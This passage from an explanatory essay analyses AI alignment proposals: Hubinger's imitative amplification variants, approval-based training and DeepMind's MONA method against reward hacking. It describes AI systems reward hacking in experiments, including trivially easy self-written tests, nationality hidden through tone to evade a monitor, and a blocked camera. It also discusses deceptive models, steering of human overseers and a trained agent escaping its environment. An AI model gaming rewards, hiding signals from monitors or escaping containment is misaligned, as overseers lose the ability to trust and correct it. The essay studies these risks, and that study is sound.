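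The closest later test of the myopic part comes from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for the rewards that follow it, so a system can learn to set up a cheat several steps ahead. Under MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", the system chooses the action a in situation s that maximises

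r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this prediction without waiting to see what happens, so the system can plan ahead only in ways that look good to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer rewarded tests for being correct but not for being thorough. Ordinary training produced correct but trivially easy tests, and code that passed them but did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA got a lower reward in training but did better on the good tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times with different random seeds.

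In a second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then made each decision from the rewritten text alone. In this artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance did not change, and its score was about the best possible without knowing nationality. The monitor mattered less than one might expect, since the ordinary model still hid mentions of nationality in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded them.

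The third experiment used a simple grid in which a system earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. It could earn a second point by blocking the camera that would have ended the game after the first point. The system learned to block the camera when it was trained on rewards far enough in the future, but not when it was trained with MONA.

These results support Hubinger's use of a single-step signal, but they do little to address his worry about gaming, because MONA works only against cheats that need several steps. A flattering reply needs only one step, as does code that lists the expected outputs of the tests. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a MONA system still has an incentive to manipulate its overseer's present approval. MONA also does not guarantee that the system has no goal of its own. It removes one reason training might produce long-range cheating, but Hubinger's deceptive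 model would already have a reason to cheat.

None of the three overseers was a human consulting the model being trained, and such help may weaken the method. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a fixed copy of the model would go on to handle the application, the hidden signals about nationality returned. They also warn against relying uncritically on a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. Traders might spot the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward without saying why. H faces the same danger when asking M whether an answer will work out well, unless M also explains its prediction in terms H can check.

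### Competitiveness

Hubinger was unsure whether training for approval would be more efficient than training for imitation. M may learn more from a rated example if judging an answer is easier than producing one. But imitation can also provide a detailed signal if a strong language model measures the distance between two answers, and that signal is mathematically more convenient for training. If training for approval leads M to hide how it games its ratings, Amp(M) will also find it harder to become confident that M is safe, so M may rarely pass the safety check.

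He was equally undecided about the finished system. Training for approval could make it stronger than HCH by letting in ideas that people would recognise as good but never think of. It could also fill the tree with ideas that sound convincing but turn out to be useless. Developers would soon notice if those ideas failed quickly, but if they took years to fail, as a badly designed transit system might, approval would look more competitive than it was.

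Farquhar and colleagues argue that MONA can surpass imitation, but that a system limited to plans its overseer understands will miss some excellent ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who rated moves in advance would probably have rejected it. An amplified overseer might have approved it, but only if M could already explain why the move was good.

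## Competitiveness and the addition of reinforcement learning

Hubinger preferred imitation to approval because he thought it was safer, but he was less sure that it could compete. Proposals 10 and 11 keep imitation and add reinforcement learning in case imitation alone is not competitive.

### How much M can learn from imitation

When M is a language model, the usual measure of its distance from Amp(M) is the probability M gave to the words Amp(M) wrote. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hubinger wondered how rich a training signal this would be. Every word in an answer gives M some information, but the measure ignores which words matter. Suppose a 100-word plan for defending a network contains 99 routine words and one that names the server to shut down. Training reduces the sum of −ln p over all the words, where p is the probability M gave to each. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 for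 every routine word lowers the sum by about 5.4. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.90 for the server's name lowers it by only 4.5, even though a plan with the wrong server is useless.

Critics similarly complained that imitation treats every training example as equally important. Hubinger answered that developers could select the most instructive questions or give important examples more weight. The extra weight would not change the target, because a model that matches every answer perfectly has no error, however the examples are weighted.

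Hubinger was fairly optimistic overall that imitative amplification could be competitive. It is a language-modelling problem, so it should benefit from general progress on language models, and he cited the success of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. He was less sure that developers could collect enough human answers, or that a myopic imitator would learn to plan well over long periods. If imitation needed only a constant factor more resources than its rivals, he thought developers could probably manage.

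### Tasks that language does not cover

Hubinger expected imitation of human language, including embedded images and video, to be competitive for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. He thought this gap would matter little if the first very advanced AI was used mainly to help design the next one.

One reader thought the problem was much wider, arguing that a chess program that needed human feedback on every move could never keep up with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself. Another reader suggested asking people only which outcomes are desirable and letting the system learn by experiment which actions produce them. The same reader doubted that people could give feedback on outcomes alone, since in ordinary life they judge actions and outcomes together.

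AlphaZero closely resembles amplification, as Christiano and colleagues point out. A search program uses AlphaZero's network to evaluate many possible continuations and finds a better move than the network would alone, and the network is then trained on the search's results. In amplification, H takes the place of the search program. But the search is designed to win, whereas the aim in amplification comes only from H's choices. Amplification is meant for tasks where no program can score the results, so chess is not a fair test of it. But many valuable tasks do have some kind of score, and pure imitation doesn't use it.

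### The cost of passing inspection

Oversight can also make a proposal less competitive. Under proposal 2, training might hardly ever produce a model transparent enough for Amp(M) to approve. Proposal 3 could need much more of the overseer's time, but it also trains M to pass inspection.

Suppose one training run in ten passes the check under proposal 2, and developers start again after each failure. They will need ten runs on average. If proposal 3 doubled the cost of a run but half the runs passed, they would need two runs on average, which would cost as much as four ordinary runs. The saving is useful only if M does not pass by overfitting to the check, and Hubinger left open whether training against the check would make models more or less transparent.

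### Whether hard problems can be split up

Even a perfect imitation of HCH can do only what HCH can do. Hubinger thought that whether this is enough depends on whether people can always break a task they cannot do into easier ones. He gave flashes of insight as an example of something a tree of people might be unable to reproduce. However, only the people who supply the training data need to be able to split up problems, and developers can train them to do it.

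Christiano and colleagues argued that the requirement is weaker than it sounds, because splitting a problem doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of M working together do 10 per cent better than one copy, the next version of M has something to learn. Twenty-five such gains in a row would multiply performance by about eleven, though the gains might not continue at that rate. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite handicaps such as office politics, which copies of M don't have. The copies can also work one after another, which helps with tasks that people can't easily do in parallel.

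The main example is the choice between two transit systems. H asks M to compare the systems' usefulness, costs and risks. Comparing usefulness leads to questions about particular routes and groups of riders, and comparing costs leads to questions about construction, maintenance and disruption. H must still decide how much each consideration counts, and M is supposed to learn those value judgments along with the facts.

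Transit planning suits the method because people already know roughly which questions to ask. Wei Dai's harder example was designing a strong cipher, which requires trying to break each candidate. Under pure imitation, H would need to be an expert codebreaker to organise that attempt. Even then, the tree would be limited to known kinds of attack, unless H could also use it to invent new ones. Reinforcement learning would not need H's expertise, because a program can check whether an attack has recovered a secret message.

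The 2018 experiments do not settle the matter, since a hand-written program did the splitting. OpenAI said at the time that using people would introduce complications, and planned to use them later. The experiments do show that M can learn to give quickly an answer that a slow procedure would produce. In one task, M had to add up a function's values over all six-digit strings of 0s and 1s that fit a pattern with blanks. The program filled the first blank with 0 and then with 1, asked M for the two sums, and added them. Following this procedure to the end for a pattern with six blanks would mean adding 64 values, but M learned to give the total directly.

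In the shortest-path task, by contrast, the program asked M for a good first step, got a second candidate either from M or by picking a neighbouring point at random, and used M's distance estimates to choose between them. The loop improved a guess by comparing it with another, without splitting the problem into smaller ones. Perhaps a tree of people could find some insights by producing many guesses and keeping the best. But Saunders had this kind of search in mind when he argued that imitation can turn into approval-seeking, so it may bring back the risks of approval.

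Even if people could split up every problem, the training questions would still have to cover all the subquestions H might ask, or M would answer some that it wasn't trained on. Christiano and colleagues could arrange this coverage easily in their toy tasks, but for real tasks they left it to the system's designer.

### One kind of competitiveness or two

A reader of Hubinger's comparison doubted that training competitiveness and performance competitiveness are separate. The reader argued that if more training always gives a better system, a weak system just needs more training, so all that matters is how much performance developers get for their money. The reply was that most training methods eventually level off, as AlphaZero's playing strength did, and then need new ideas to improve further. The reader accepted this for a single model but not for a family of models, since GPT-3 presumably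 cost more to train than GPT-2 and was better.

Suppose imitation reaches a score of 70 × (1 − e^(−C)) for a training budget C, while reinforcement learning reaches 100 × (1 − e^(−C/4)). Imitation scores higher with a budget of 1 (44 versus 22), but reinforcement learning scores higher with a budget of 8 (86 versus 70). A single number for efficiency can't show both that imitation learns faster in this example and that it has a lower maximum score.

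Using a larger model does not remove amplification's ceiling. A larger model can imitate HCH more closely, but closer imitation will not solve a problem that HCH cannot solve. The two kinds of competitiveness therefore need different remedies, which matters for judging what reinforcement learning adds.

### Rewarding M for the human's results

In proposal 10, M learns to imitate Amp(M) and also earns a reward when Amp(M) does well in some environment. If the environment is a simulated computer network, H defends it with M's advice, and M's reward depends on how well the defence goes. Relaxed adversarial training supplies a third part of the objective. Leaving that part aside, training minimises

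imitation loss − b × reward,

where b is the weight on the reward.

Suppose M can give one of two answers. Answer A matches Amp(M) exactly, so its imitation loss is 0, and it receives a reward of 0.6. Answer B has an imitation loss of 0.3 and receives a reward of 1.0. Subtracting b times the reward from the imitation loss gives totals of −0.6b for A and 0.3 − b for B, so B has the lower total once b exceeds 0.75. If developers then anneal b to zero, A has the lower total again.

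Hubinger expected that developers would usually want to anneal towards imitation, because HCH is much easier to understand than whatever behaviour wins in a complex environment. The reward could still make training faster, because it would give M a richer signal than imitation alone and let developers train M directly on long tasks where it is hard to tell which early step led to success. Rewards in such tasks may be rare, and imitation would help because M can copy every answer from Amp(M). The drawback is that developers have to run the environment.

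But it is unclear whether M would keep the skills it learned from the reward once the reward is gone. If HCH could also show those skills, M might keep them. If not, training M to imitate HCH would remove them, as in the example, where M gives up the extra 0.4 of reward. So annealing to imitation can make HCH easier to reach, but it cannot raise the limit on what HCH can do. It also makes HCH easier to reach only if success in the environment goes together with good imitation. Hubinger thought that language modelling and tasks based on human approval were good candidates for this.

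One candidate was debate, which Hubinger worked out in *Synthesizing amplification and debate*. Two copies of Amp(M) argue before a judge, and M is rewarded when its side wins and is also trained to imitate Amp(M). After each argument, Amp(M) decides whether to continue the debate. If it always stops after the first argument, the method is plain imitative amplification. The longer the debates run, the closer it comes to pure debate. Hubinger hoped the length would adjust by itself, with long debates only on questions where a first answer was not good enough.

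### Limiting the distance from HCH

Instead of annealing, developers could combine the two signals by letting M pursue as much reward as it can while staying within a fixed distance of HCH. In the example above, a limit of 0.2 would rule out answer B and a limit of 0.4 would allow it. This could produce a system that does better than HCH, but its safety would no longer follow from the safety of HCH. Hubinger thought the system's safety would depend on how developers measured the distance and on whether HCH stays safe when changed slightly.

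The choice of measure matters. Suppose the distance between two answers runs from 0 to 1 and the limit applies to the average over all questions. A limit of 0.01 would allow M to give a completely different answer to one question in a hundred, which might be enough for a deceptive model. A limit on each answer would be safer but would exclude more of the improvements that the reward was meant to bring.

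Developers of current language models often use a similar restraint. They begin with a reference model, usually one that learned by prediction and imitation, and then apply reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from it. In a common version, training maximises the average of

r − β × ln(p/p₀),

where r is the reward for an answer, p and p₀ are the probabilities that the new model and the reference model give to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model gives an answer probability 0.20 and the reference model gives it 0.05, the penalty is β × ln 4. With β = 0.1 that comes to about 0.14.

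A large enough reward can outweigh this penalty for any amount of drift, whereas Hubinger's limit is absolute. Developers can also run the reference model, but nobody can run HCH, so in practice Hubinger's limit would have to be measured from Amp(M), which changes whenever M does. If M could move 0.1 away from Amp(M) in each round, and each change carried over into Amp(M), ten rounds might take M ten times that distance from where pure imitation would have led.

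### What the reward does to M's incentives

The reward in proposal 10 depends on what happens after M answers. This makes it harder for an overseer to check that M is myopic, because even a small weight on long-term reward pushes M towards optimizing for consequences. Hubinger regarded this as a trade-off, since imitation most needs supplementing on tasks with distant rewards.

M also earns its reward by changing what a human does, which might teach it to trick the human. A reader of the debate scheme gave an example that involves no ill will. Suppose M advises H in rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy is to play each move a third of the time. H dislikes paper, and when M recommends it, H plays rock instead a third of the time. M should recommend paper 50 per cent of the time, scissors 33 per cent and rock 17 per cent, so that H ends up playing each move equally often. M's advice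 now steers H instead of reporting what M would do itself, which conflicts with the goal of imitating Amp(M)'s answers. Hubinger was not very worried about this effect on the debate, because he mostly wanted the process to end at amplification.

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced such steering in the MONA loan experiment, although the model was steering its own later decisions. A human might be harder to steer with hidden signals but easier to persuade.

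The reward could also help with oversight. M can earn it only if H understands and uses M's advice, so M has to learn to explain itself, which may make it easier to inspect. Hubinger thought this benefit could be significant if the skills that bring success in the environment are also the skills an overseer needs.

### Training a separate agent and then discarding it

In proposal 11, the reward goes to a separate agent, written π, which developers train by reinforcement learning while Amp(M) oversees it. M learns to imitate Amp(M) and to help H predict what π will do and how the environment will respond. If π defends a network, H might ask M which connections π is about to block and why, and M does well if H's prediction is right. When training ends, developers discard π and deploy only M.

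Christiano had described a similar arrangement in a comment quoted in *Synthesizing amplification and debate*. He imagined an agent and a question-answerer that improve together, with the question-answerer always knowing everything the agent knows. Developers would train both at every step rather than build a good agent first.

Hubinger claims that M still ends up as HCH at the lowest possible loss, even without annealing all the way to imitation, provided HCH can fully predict both π and the environment. The reasoning is simple. Write the objective as

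w × (imitation loss) + v × (prediction loss),

with both weights above zero. If HCH makes both losses as small as they can be, no other behaviour can have a lower total, whatever the weights. Nor does HCH have to predict the unpredictable. If the environment contains a coin toss, HCH need only do as well as the best possible predictor.

If HCH falls short of that, the claim fails. Suppose HCH has an imitation loss of 0 and a prediction loss of 0.20, while another model has a loss of 0.05 on each. With equal weights, HCH's total is 0.20 and the other model's is 0.10, so training favours the other model. Training would favour HCH only if the imitation weight w were more than three times the prediction weight v.

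HCH would probably fall short in the cases that matter. Developers train π because it may find strategies that people would not, and someone who could always predict a chess master's next move could play like the master. Because HCH is an unbounded tree, its humans could in principle predict π by working through its calculations by hand. But then they would be running a program they don't understand, which Hubinger wants to forbid. His condition is therefore easiest to meet when π has learned only what careful people could work out for themselves. In that case, proposal 11 may reach HCH sooner but does not go beyond it, which is also the limitation of the annealed version of proposal 10.

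It could be a fast route because developers can train π with few restrictions and can generally transfer what one model has learned to another. But they have to train two models, and it may be hard for the second to explain the first.

Proposal 11 is better than proposal 10 for checking myopia. M's extra task is only to help with predictions, so it gets no reward for what happens later. However, M has to predict an agent that may plan far ahead, and Hubinger thought it could be difficult for M to stay myopic while doing this.

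π is the greater danger because it could cause harm during training, before it is discarded. A capable and deceptive π could break out of its test environment or choose actions that influence what M learns. Amp(M) must therefore be able to inspect π's internals and predict that π will become dangerous before it does. Training M to predict π should help, but only while M can still explain what π is doing. If π improves faster than that, developers must slow its improvement and lose some of the speed that was the reason for training it.
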